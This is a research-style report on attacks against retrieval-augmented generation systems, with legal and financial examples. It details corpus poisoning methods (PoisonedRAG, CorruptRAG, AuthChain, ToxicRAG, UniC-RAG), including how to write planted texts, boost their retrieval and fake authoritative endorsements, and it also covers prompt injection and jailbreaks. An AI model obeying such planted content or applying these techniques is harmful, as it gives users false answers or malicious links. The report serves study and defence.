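# Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation: poisoned documents, jailbreaks, and the evidence from law and finance

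## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where attackers can reach it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. On its own, the model answers from what it learned in training. A RAG system first searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for relevant passages, and the model then writes an answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. It lets a model use material that is newer than its training data or private to one organisation, and the answer can include citations for a reader to check. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which together dominate American legal research, both sell RAG products to lawyers, and the same design can answer questions about company accounts.

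The reliance on documents is also a weakness. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an attacker need not touch the model or the user's prompt. Changing what the system retrieves may be enough to change its answers.

### One legal question, step by step

A solicitor might type this question. A builder in Leeds finished a flat in March 2023 and sold it, and the buyer has since found defects that make it unfit to live in. How long does she have to sue? She may have two claims under English law, with different time limits. For breach of an ordinary contract, section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980* allows six years from when the cause of action accrued. Section 4B of the same Act, added by section 135 of the Building Safety Act 2022, allows fifteen years for a claim under the Defective Premises Act 1972. That limit was also six years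 until 28 June 2022, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Civil legal action for residential building defects* (2023).

Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator loads the corpus with statutes, judgments, commentary and the firm's own memoranda, a step called ingestion. Software then splits the text into chunks, often of a fixed size, which can separate a passage from information about its status. For example, the British government's legislation website puts a banner above old versions of a statute, and a 2003 view of the *Limitation Act 1980* has the words "Version Superseded: 04/05/2017" above section 5. A chunk that starts below the banner contains the section's wording but nothing to show that the version is old. This is harmless for section 5, because the six-year rule still stands, but a 2003 copy of the whole Act lacks section 4B, and nothing in the chunks would show that it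 is missing.

Next, an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When the solicitor's question arrives, the system embeds it too, and a component called the retriever scores the chunks against it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, a study of planted documents, write the score as

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T))$$

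Here Q is the question and T is one text in the corpus. The encoders f_Q and f_T turn the question and the text into vectors, and they may be the same encoder or a pair trained together. Sim measures how close the two vectors are, for instance by their dot product or by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, and it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever passes on the k texts with the highest scores (the "top k"), and the operator chooses k.

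The formula has no term for truth, date, court or author, so retrieval can miss the right passage even when nobody has attacked the system. Suppose that k is 2 and the corpus holds a law firm's 2019 note on how long a buyer has to sue a builder. With invented scores, the note might get 0.88, section 5 might get 0.81, and section 4B, whose opening words are about "a relevant provision" and mention neither builders nor flats, might get 0.74. The model then receives the note and section 5, which both point to six years, but not section 4B, which gives fifteen.

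Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each shortlisted passage and reorders the list. It cannot add passages that the first search missed. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a theoretical paper on legal retrieval from Brazil's Federal Senate, de Martim (2026) also points out that scoring each passage against the question does not encode which legal provisions depend on which others. Finally, the system combines the operator's standing instructions, the chosen passages and the question into one text, called the context, and the model uses it to write an answer with citations.

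A system can cite a real source that does not support its answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the LexisNexis product for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real case by another judge. The researchers think this was probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the text used the word "judge" many times.

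### Where attackers act and what they want

Xu and colleagues sort attacks by which of four points the attacker reaches first. At the corpus, the attacker plants or alters a document before any search takes place. At the retrieval step, the attacker interferes with the query, the ranking or the retriever itself, for example by appending odd strings to a query so that false documents rank higher, or by building a hidden trigger into an encoder that others will reuse. In the retrieved context, text that the search has already selected carries instructions to the model. At extraction, the attacker asks questions designed to draw private content out of the corpus. One attack can involve several of these points. For example, a planted PDF with a hidden command enters through the corpus and takes effect in the context. Xu and colleagues classify it as a corpus attack, which is one reason why 42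 of the 64 attack papers in their survey are in that category.

The same survey classifies attacks by the three classical aims of computer security. An attack on integrity produces a wrong answer, an attack on availability produces a refusal or a failure, and an attack on confidentiality produces a leak. The Leeds buyer would see, respectively, a confident "six years", a message that the system cannot help, or a passage from another client's file. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides threats among corpus, retriever and generator, and names accuracy, privacy and fairness as the targets. The sections below mainly cover wrong answers and refusals.

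An attacker may be able to extract private information from the corpus just by asking the system questions. In a membership attack, the attacker tries to learn whether the corpus contains a particular document. For a law firm, a yes could reveal that it acts for a company under investigation. Xu and colleagues describe one method in which the attacker asks questions whose answers depend on that document being there. Other attacks recover a chosen record, or use repeated queries to rebuild as much of an unknown corpus as possible, following the links between documents. The defences against leaks are mostly access control, encryption and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that outputs reveal little about any one record. They have little in common with the defences against false documents.

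An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their point of access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of a system, including the model's weights, "black-box" for one with minimal knowledge, and "grey-box" for anything between. For a RAG system, these labels need to specify which component they cover. The white-box attacker in *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, has the retriever's parameters but cannot read the corpus or query the language model, which makes the term much narrower than in NIST's usage. The paper's black-box attacker cannot even query the retriever. The white-box case is still realistic because operators often use public retrievers. The paper gives the example of NVIDIA's ChatRTX, whose default retriever anyone can download.

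### False content, hidden instructions and jailbreaks

Poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In the Leeds example, poisoning would mean planting an article that contains no command but states, in good legal prose, that buyers have three years to sue. The model reports what the passages state, as its operator wants, but the planted passage is false.

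In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead hides an instruction to the model in a document, such as to leave the fifteen-year limit out of any answer. This can work because, as NIST explains, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The attacker is not the user and needs only to control some outside material that the system will read.

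In NIST's classification, a jailbreak is an input from the user that gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. Someone might ask the legal assistant for help forging a completion certificate and phrase the request so that the model complies. This can happen even when every document in the corpus is sound. NIST therefore adds misuse to the list of attackers' aims, alongside compromising integrity, availability and privacy. Xu and colleagues' survey excludes jailbreaks that arrive only in the prompt but includes those carried by retrieved material. These do occur, as an attacker can plant a document designed to make the model give a forbidden answer.

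These differences determine which defences can work. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms, and argue that poisoned text is stealthier because it contains no instruction to detect. Their claim was about the injections known in 2024. Checking a document's facts, however, will not find a hidden command in an otherwise true article.

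Law adds a case that fits none of these. The model may follow a genuine document that does not apply, like the 2019 note above, and a check for forgery would not catch it. This report uses the term "misleading authority" for any statute, case or expert statement in the model's context that is false, outdated, inapplicable or misdescribed. It can get there by accident, or because someone with an interest in the outcome uploaded it. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" when it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply, and they count it as a hallucination, although computer scientists would normally call an answer grounded if it matches the passages supplied.

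In one example from American abortion law, the LexisNexis product stated the "undue burden" test as current law. It cited a real decision that no court had overturned, and the product's own citation checker showed a positive symbol beside the case. But that decision described the test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The three commercial legal tools gave false or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of just over 200 questions in spring 2024, with no attacker involved. The products have changed since, so these rates are out of date. They still matter for tests of attacks on legal systems, because some of the wrong answers after an attack would have been wrong without it.

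### Why a genuine document can be the wrong one

Whether a legal text governs a question depends on the territory, the date, and the rank of the body that produced the text. The official copy of section 5 is marked "E+W", for England and Wales, so it does not apply to a flat in Glasgow, even if its words closely match the question.

Always preferring the newest document does not work when a legal question depends on dates. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor on trial for negligence, who must be judged by the medical knowledge of the day on which the doctor acted. A system that consults only the latest literature would apply later findings. The paper notes that precedents and statutes raise the same problem. De Martim gives the example of someone asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not,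 because an amendment added the right in 2000. The successive versions of that article share most of their words, so their embeddings lie close together, and a similarity search has no principled way to pick the one in force in 1999. A system can also go wrong because a law may enter the official record on one day and take effect on another.

Courts can change how they interpret a law while its text stays the same. The clause on the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has read the same since 1988. De Martim recounts that a 1991 ruling held that the clause did not bar imprisonment after a second-instance conviction, a 2009 ruling required a final judgment first, a 2016 ruling returned to the earlier view, and rulings in 2019 restored the 2009 position. A corpus containing all these rulings includes genuine authority both for and against imprisonment before a final judgment.

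Retrieval systems can also go wrong over which court's ruling takes precedence. The Oxford post on building defects describes a Court of Appeal ruling in a dispute between the developer BDW and the engineering firm URS. The Supreme Court has since given judgment in *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd*, so a system that retrieves only the 2023 post relies on a ruling that is no longer the highest authority in the case. Dates also matter in this dispute, because third-party claims against BDW over the defects would have been out of time when it paid for repairs, and Parliament changed the time limits during the litigation. Magesh and colleagues found cruder errors about precedence, including a Westlaw answer stating that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

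The meaning of a sentence in a statute can depend on where it appears. Item VI(b) of Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution names "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the words that forbid taxing them appear earlier in the article. A chunk boundary may separate the item from those words, leaving a passage that names these groups but grants them nothing.

One response is to build these relations into the search. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes systems that store each provision as a series of dated versions and rank sources by legal hierarchy and citation. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) goes further and treats structure, validity and provenance (a checkable record of where a text came from) as constraints on retrieval, arguing that better embeddings alone will not supply them. De Martim makes the same case, but by argument, without comparing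 systems experimentally. Dates and court labels seem a clear improvement on similarity alone, but they also give an attacker something new to falsify, since a filter that relies on labels will promote any document that carries the right one.

### Who can write to the corpus

In litigation, the opposing party can get text into a retrieval system because parties must give documents to each other and to the court, and those documents go into whatever software the recipients use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, alerts judges to "white text", which computers can read but people can't see. *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, a post on the website of Judge Schlegel in the United States, raises the possibility that software could read a different document from the one the judge sees. The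 post presents this as a thought exercise and reports no case of it.

Clients and suppliers have access too. *Security for Legal SaaS*, a series of lessons for developers of legal software, lists four routes for an attack: client uploads, compromised feeds of case law or regulation, clause libraries that several firms share, and edits to a document's title, date or author that change when the search returns it. It is a minor source and describes routes rather than incidents, but the routes follow from how such systems take in material. The possible attackers described by Zou and colleagues also include insiders, Wikipedia editors, and anyone who can publish a web page or a false news story that a system will later collect.

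One example from finance is planted text that falsely states that a company faces bankruptcy. The harm can also be smaller and harder to notice. NIST illustrates RAG with a financial assistant that is asked for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020 and answers $2.5 billion, based on two retrieved documents. A data supplier who changed one figure in one of those documents could change the answer. A genuine report for the wrong quarter could also change it, without any malice.

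How easily an attacker can plant text depends on the corpus. An outsider would struggle to insert anything into a publisher's edited database of statutes, but an opposing party can plant text in the documents it hands over, and anyone can publish a page for a public web index to pick up. Experiments that assume the attacker can plant a few texts are therefore much more realistic for an opposing party's documents and the web index than for the statute database.

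Several kinds of evidence cover what happens next, and they measure different things. Laboratory studies plant documents in a test corpus and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Some defences come with a proof that an answer cannot change while the attacker controls no more than a stated number of passages. Tests in law and finance present false authority or forbidden requests to models directly, often with no search step. Reports from deployed systems record what people have tried against them.

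## Laboratory attacks on a question the attacker knows in advance

In the basic experiment on poisoned documents, the attacker knows what someone will ask, picks a wrong answer, and adds a few texts to the corpus so that the system gives that answer. PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, established this design in 2024, and its final version appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025. Later attack papers reuse its question sets and compare their results with it. The models it tested, such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2, are now old, so its success rates don't show how well the attack works on current models, but its explanation of why a planted text works is still useful.

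### How PoisonedRAG builds a planted text

The attacker starts with a list of M questions and chooses a wrong answer for each. In the paper's running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add N texts per question. Zou and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

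Here Q_i is a question and R_i is the wrong answer the attacker has chosen for it. D is the clean corpus, Γ is the set of planted texts, and E is the set of k texts that the retriever fetches from the two combined. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the model answers R_i and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the attack success rate (ASR), and the attacker chooses Γ to maximize it.

The attacker can see neither the corpus nor the model, so cannot solve this directly. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions for each planted text. The text should rank among the top k for its question (the retrieval condition), and the model should give the wrong answer when the text is in its context (the generation condition). They check the generation condition with the planted text as the only context, reasoning that a text that produces the wrong answer alone will probably also produce it alongside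 other texts. This is a rule of thumb, and the other texts turn out to affect the answer a good deal.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will rank near the top but contains no answer, while a persuasive passage for the wrong answer may share too few words with the question to rank highly. Zou and colleagues therefore join two texts, P = S ⊕ I, where S raises the rank, I contains the false claim, and ⊕ means placing one text after the other.

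To produce I, the attacker asks a language model (GPT-4 in the main experiments) for a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer. The attacker then tests the passage by asking a model the question with the passage as its only context. If the model does not give the wrong answer, the attacker tries again, up to 50 times. This took an average of 1.2 to 2.7 queries per passage, depending on the question set.

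In the black-box setting, S is just the question itself, because no text is more similar to a question than the question. A white-box attacker, who has the retriever's parameters, can search for something better:

$$S=\underset{S'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(S'\oplus I)\big)$$

The attacker looks for the opening S′ that brings the whole planted text closest to the question in the retriever's vector space. The experiments used HotFlip, an existing method that swaps words according to their effect on the score. It took about 26 seconds per text and often left a string of disconnected words in front of an otherwise normal passage.

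### A worked example: three years instead of six

Suppose people in the fictional country of Norland have six years to sue for breach of contract. A builder who expects a claim wants a legal assistant to tell customers that they have three years. The assistant fetches five texts per question, and the five best clean texts score 0.81, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70.

The builder plants one text that scores 0.85. It ranks first and pushes out the clean text that scores 0.70, so the model receives one false text and four clean ones. A score of 0.71 would have pushed out the same text, since a planted text only has to beat the fifth-best clean one to reach the model. If the builder instead plants five texts that all score above 0.81, the model receives no clean texts, even though the law of Norland is still in the corpus.

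Zou and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on real questions, varying how many of the five fetched texts were planted. The right-hand column below gives their black-box results on Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions.

| Planted texts scoring above 0.81 | Clean texts the model still sees in the Norland example | Success rate on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 | 48% |
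| 2 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.76 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.79 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 5 | none | 100% |

The percentages are averages over general-knowledge questions and can't be used to predict the result for a question about contract law. In these tests, one planted text among five succeeded about half the time, and adding a second raised the success rate more than adding any later one.

### What PoisonedRAG achieved

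The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The corpus for Natural Questions held 2,681,468 clean texts from Wikipedia, and the one for HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one article, held 5,233,329. The MS-MARCO corpus held 8,841,823 texts from the web. GPT-4 generated the wrong answers that the attacks tried to produce. With no attack, the default model, Google's PaLM 2, answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively.

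When the attacker planted five texts per question and the retriever fetched five, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Its success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97% across all eight models. Knowing the retriever's parameters hardly helped the attacker. On Natural Questions, the retriever fetched all the texts planted in the white-box attack and 96% of those planted in the black-box attack, but PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer equally often in both.

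These counts treat an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the output, so they can overstate the success rate. In one case, the planted text set its claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 repeated this before naming the real composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*. This still counted as a success. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 92%.

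When the planted texts contained only the question, the retriever fetched all of them, but only 3% of attacks on Natural Questions succeeded. With only the false passage, 69% succeeded on Natural Questions and all succeeded on HotpotQA. An ordinary false article on the right subject can therefore be enough for an attack to succeed, without anything added to raise its rank.

The effect of the number of texts fetched (k) depends mostly on the number planted (N). Success was high while k was no larger than N, and it fell as further clean texts came in. Raising N helped the attacker only until N reached k, because the context then had no room for more planted texts. Fetching many more texts was only a partial defense. With k at 50 and five planted texts, about a tenth of the context was false, and the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

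Zou and colleagues tried three other defences. Rewording the user's question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. They also tried filtering texts by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text's wording is to a language model. The filter could not catch most planted texts without also rejecting many clean ones, because GPT-4 had written the false passages in fluent English. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text was worded differently. A later section covers the stronger defences researchers have since built.

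More elaborate systems gave some protection. Attack success on Natural Questions fell to 77% with Self-RAG, in which the model assesses its own use of the documents, and to 78% with CRAG, which grades the documents before use. An agent that decided when to search gave the wrong answer on 72% of the questions. A much larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages made little difference, as the black-box attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions.

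Across 1,000 questions that the black-box attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. An operator who tested the system with a random sample of questions would probably see nothing wrong.

### Outnumbering the truth, or explaining it away

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that PoisonedRAG relies on planted texts outnumbering those with the right answer. Planting that many takes effort and makes detection more likely. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the five texts retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three texts supported the right answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them.

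The same finding implies that a single planted text is more dangerous than it looks. Suppose that in Norland only the texts at 0.81 and 0.70 state the six-year limit, while the others discuss contract claims in general. One planted text at 0.85 pushes out the text at 0.70, so the model receives one text that states three years and one that states six. A single PoisonedRAG text is still much less effective than five. Zhang and colleagues measured a black-box success rate of 52% to 69% for one text on Natural Questions across four OpenAI models.

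Zhang and colleagues' own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question to discredit the texts that give the correct answer. The planted text opens with the question, describes the correct answer as outdated, and presents the wrong answer as the latest finding. A true text in the context then looks like an example of the old view. The attacker must know the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider realistic because anyone who can use the system can ask it the question beforehand. In a second version, a language model rewrites the planted text as a connected passage so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

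The two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and fetching up to 30 texts instead of five made little difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested a strengthened form of fetching more texts, which they call correct knowledge expansion. It cut the success rate of the one-text PoisonedRAG attack from 69% to 14% on Natural Questions, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts, and wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean texts in the CorruptRAG test.

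This attack is hard to detect in law because genuine legal notices take the same form. A planted text about Norland might report that a reform had cut the limit from six years to three, much as a true note for the Leeds buyer in the previous section would report that a 2022 Act had replaced six years with fifteen. A filter that rejected texts for calling an older rule outdated would also reject notices of real amendments, so the system would need to check whether the reform exists.

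### Evidence chains and borrowed authority

A question that depends on several linked facts is harder to attack with one planted text. For example, someone might ask how long a customer has to sue on a contract in the country whose capital is Port Ansel. The system must first identify the country as Norland and then find Norland's time limit. A planted text that covers only the time limit may rank below texts about Port Ansel and not be retrieved.

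*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that puts all the links into one document. A language model first identifies what information the question seeks and lists the people, places or things in it, along with the relations between them. It then drafts a passage that gives the wrong answer. A second step checks whether the passage covers every item and relation, and returns it for revision if not, which took 1.3 rounds on average. The last step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. Because the document need not copy the question, it reads more naturally than a PoisonedRAG text, with an average perplexity of 33 compared with 70.

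Averaged over six models, AuthChain succeeded on 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS-MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions. The success rate of PoisonedRAG with one poisoned text was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. AuthChain was less effective when related conversation came before the question, perhaps because the conversation gave the model more support for the right answer. After three rounds of such conversation, its success rate against GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%.

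Chang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the endorsement. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents and altered genuine documents so that they gave wrong answers. When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o followed the false ones 2.5% of the time. Adding an institution and a recent date to the false documents raised this to 46.1%. This seems to be their most relevant result for law, where readers have good reason to give weight to the court or body behind a statement, and a planted text can falsely name one.

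Adding the chain of evidence to true documents also raises accuracy. When three-quarters of the documents were false, GPT-4o answered 79.7% of questions correctly with the original supporting documents and 88.2% after Chang and colleagues rewrote them to spell out the links. An operator could presumably do the same in the corpus, for instance by storing each statutory limit together with the claims, dates and territory it covers.

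### Imitating a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdversarialCoT*, plant a document that imitates those steps. The attacker first asks the system some questions and observes how the model typically opens its reasoning, moves between pieces of evidence and reaches a conclusion. Another language model then writes a document that follows the same structure but reaches the wrong answer.

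If the retriever doesn't return the document, the attacker makes it more relevant to the question. If the model reads the document but rejects it, the attacker looks in the model's reasoning for the evidence it relied on and adds a rebuttal to the document. The experiments allowed three rounds of revision.

Song and colleagues separate the two stages of an attack with a simple identity:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{ASR}_r\times\mathrm{ASR}_g$$

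ASR_r is the share of planted documents that reach the top k, and ASR_g is the share of those that then produce the wrong answer. Overall success is the product of the two. For DeepSeek-R1 on MS-MARCO, 90% of the documents reached the top k and 74.4% of those succeeded, or 67% overall. Across DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GLM4.5, with 100 questions from each of the three sets, overall success ranged from 52% to 80%, compared with 21% to 47% without the revision rounds. For GLM4.5 on MS-MARCO, the paper reports 59% overall, but its two stage rates multiply to 52%.

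Song and colleagues call their attacker black-box, but it can do much more than the one in PoisonedRAG. It sees the model's reasoning and the list of fetched documents, and it can add revised versions of its poisoned text to the corpus. A product that shows only its final answer would not give the attacker the feedback needed for these revisions. The attack is probably most realistic for someone who can build a close copy of the target system and practise on it.

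### An invented change in the facts

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extends the tactic of claiming that the true answer is out of date. CorruptRAG only asserts this, whereas a ToxicRAG document acknowledges that the old answer used to be correct, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities, 15 by default. For Norland, it might describe a court backlog, a law commission's review and a reforming statute, then list institutions that apply the three-year limit. The attacker tests the document on a separate language model and may revise it twice, without using the target system.

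The attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. It beat the best rival attack by up to 11 percentage points in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other.

These figures come from a setting much easier to attack than a full corpus. For Natural Questions, the index held only 115 to 127 clean passages beside the 100 planted ones. Lu and colleagues point this out, and also state that they count a retrieval hit whenever any planted document appears, even one written for a different question. The reported 100% retrieval on Natural Questions therefore does not show that each question retrieved its own planted document.

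ToxicRAG's lead over rival attacks is also uncertain. Each result comes from a single run, and different attacks may have faced different questions. With Llama 3 8B, ToxicRAG succeeds on 88% of Natural Questions in the main results, but on 71% in the comparison of retrievers, for what appears to be the same configuration. This 17-point gap is larger than any of its margins over a rival.

The table below compares the four single-text attacks. Its last column shows PoisonedRAG's result when the same researchers limited it to one text.

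| Attack and source | How the text competes with true ones | Models | Success on Natural Questions | One-text PoisonedRAG in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | Calls the true answer outdated | Four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 85–97% | 52–69% |
| AuthChain, Chang and colleagues | Links the evidence and cites an authority | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 44–67% |
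| AdversarialCoT, Song and colleagues | Imitates the model's reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM4.5 | 52–74% | Not reported |
| ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues | Tells a story of how the answer changed | Four small models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 86–91% | 30–46% |

With one poisoned text, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranges from 30% to 69% on nominally the same questions. The simpler version of CorruptRAG scored 89% to 97% in its creators' tests but 47% to 58% in those of Lu and colleagues. The tests used different models, retrievers, corpora and scoring, so the table is not a reliable ranking of the attacks. It does suggest that a poisoned text works better when it gives the model a reason to discount the true texts than when it only makes a false claim.

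### Poisoned knowledge graphs

Some systems fetch facts from a knowledge graph, which stores them as links between named things, such as "contract claim in Norland" and "six years". An attacker with write access could add a false link directly. An attacker without write access could plant an article and rely on the software that builds the graph to extract the false link from it. One such link could affect every question whose answer passes through it, including ones the attacker never thought of. But two different time limits for the same claim can be easier to spot in a graph than in a collection of articles. Success rates from text collections do not apply to graphs, because a graph system may follow links instead of ranking passages by similarity.

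### Do newer models resist better?

Newer models seem to resist crude attacks better in some tests. Song and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. A planted instruction to ignore the other documents succeeded 65% of the time on the ordinary model and 32% on the reasoning model. The success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG fell only from 58% to 51%, and that of AdversarialCoT rose from 72% to 74%. The comparison favours AdversarialCoT, because it was the only attack that let the attacker revise the documents after seeing the model's response. But even without revision, it succeeded 56% of the time on the reasoning model and 53% on the ordinary one.

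Chang and colleagues found similar results. On MS-MARCO, one-text PoisonedRAG succeeded less often with the newer GPT-4o (25%) than with GPT-3.5 (47%), but AuthChain succeeded more often with GPT-4o (84%) than with GPT-3.5 (74%). Newer models do not always resist even simple attacks better. DeepSeek-V3-0324, the newest of the six models tested, was the most vulnerable to one-text PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, where the attack succeeded 67% of the time.

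A model's resistance may also depend on what it learned in training. In the test with 118 questions, for example, GPT-4o rarely followed plain false documents about facts that were probably in its training data. No model has learned Norland's limitation period, and the same would be true of the terms of a private contract or a company's unpublished accounts. A model with more general knowledge may therefore be harder to fool about the capital of France but not about facts missing from its training data.

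The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and most are open or small models, so the experiments don't show how the leading models of 2026 would respond. They give little reason to expect better reasoning alone to solve the problem, since a model can reason correctly from a false document and still reach a false answer.

### What these experiments take for granted

All five attacks target a question that the attacker knows in advance. The attacker has to predict the subject of the question, but the exact wording matters less. PoisonedRAG lost ten points on Natural Questions when the question was reworded, and AuthChain lost only two with GPT-4o. The builder in Norland can safely assume that an unhappy customer will ask how long she has to sue. He could hardly foresee a question about how a particular clause in her contract interacts with an email she sent in March. The next section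 covers attacks that try to cover questions nobody has predicted.

The questions also have short answers, such as a name, a date or a number, which are easy to score. A proper answer about Norland might give the six-year limit, explain when time starts to run and mention an exception for fraud. An attacker could leave "six years" intact and falsify the exception, and a test that only checks for "three" would miss this. It would also count the attack as successful if the assistant answered "six years, although one article wrongly says three". Chang and colleagues say they did not test reasoning tasks or open-ended questions.

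Finally, every experiment starts with the planted text already in the corpus, so the success rates apply only to attackers who can get it there. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Chang and colleagues leave collections with strict checks or access controls to future work, and Lu and colleagues treat write access as outside the scope of their study. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a text past a corpus's editors, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time after that has an overall chance of 4.5%. Evidence from deployed systems is needed to estimate how often attackers get text into a corpus.

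## Laboratory attacks on questions the attacker cannot predict

Researchers have tried to extend poisoning beyond a single known question by targeting a long list of likely questions, questions that contain a particular word, or questions about a topic. The attacker must still guess something about what people will ask, but the guess can be much less specific.

### One planted text for several questions

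An attacker who plants a separate text for each of 500 likely questions has to slip 500 new documents into the corpus, which is hard. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 questions with 100 texts by writing each text to lie close to several similar questions in the retriever's vector space.

The attacker first sorts the questions into 100 groups. Each group starts with one question picked at random. The attacker then fills each group in turn, up to five questions, by adding whichever remaining question is most similar, on average, to those already in it. Standard clustering methods, such as k-means, produce groups of very uneven size, and one text cannot stay close to all the questions in a large group. When Geng and colleagues used k-means on HotpotQA, two of the groups held 54 questions between them, and the retriever fetched the planted texts for only 54% of those questions.

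As in PoisonedRAG, each planted text has an opening that gets it retrieved and a second part that affects the answer. For group C_i, the attacker looks for the opening that brings the whole text closest to the group's questions on average:

$$\max_{P_i^r}\ \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{q\in C_i}\mathrm{Sim}\big(E(P_i^r\oplus P_i^g),\ E(q)\big)$$

Here P_i^r is the opening, P_i^g is the second part, and E is the retriever's encoder, which the attacker must have. The search uses HotFlip, the word-swapping method from the previous section, and starts each new opening from the one it has just finished.

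The second part is the same in all 100 texts, so the attack cannot give each user a different wrong answer. Geng and colleagues instead made the model output a link to a malicious website, a harmful computer command or a refusal. In Norland, an attacker could send every user of a legal assistant to a fake law firm's website, whatever they asked.

The table shows the results for the malicious link. For each question, the system retrieved five texts and Llama 3 8B generated the answer. The Wikipedia test used questions from Natural Questions.

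| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Questions that retrieved a planted text | Attack success | Attack success after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.7 million | 94% | 82% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 5.6 million | 99.6% | 91% | 91% |
| MS-MARCO | 10.0 million | 84% | 73% | 53% |
| Wikipedia | 47.8 million | 88% | 68% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 90%, but in the main results the attack reaches that level only on HotpotQA. HotpotQA also seems unusually easy to attack. Even when Geng and colleagues grouped its questions at random, 98.6% of them retrieved a planted text.

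PoisonedRAG, also limited to 100 texts, succeeded on only 16% to 17% of the questions in the other three sets, because each of its texts targets one question. A simpler method, which copies each question into its own text and follows it with an instruction, succeeded on 93% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 68% for UniC-RAG. However, it used 500 texts rather than 100.

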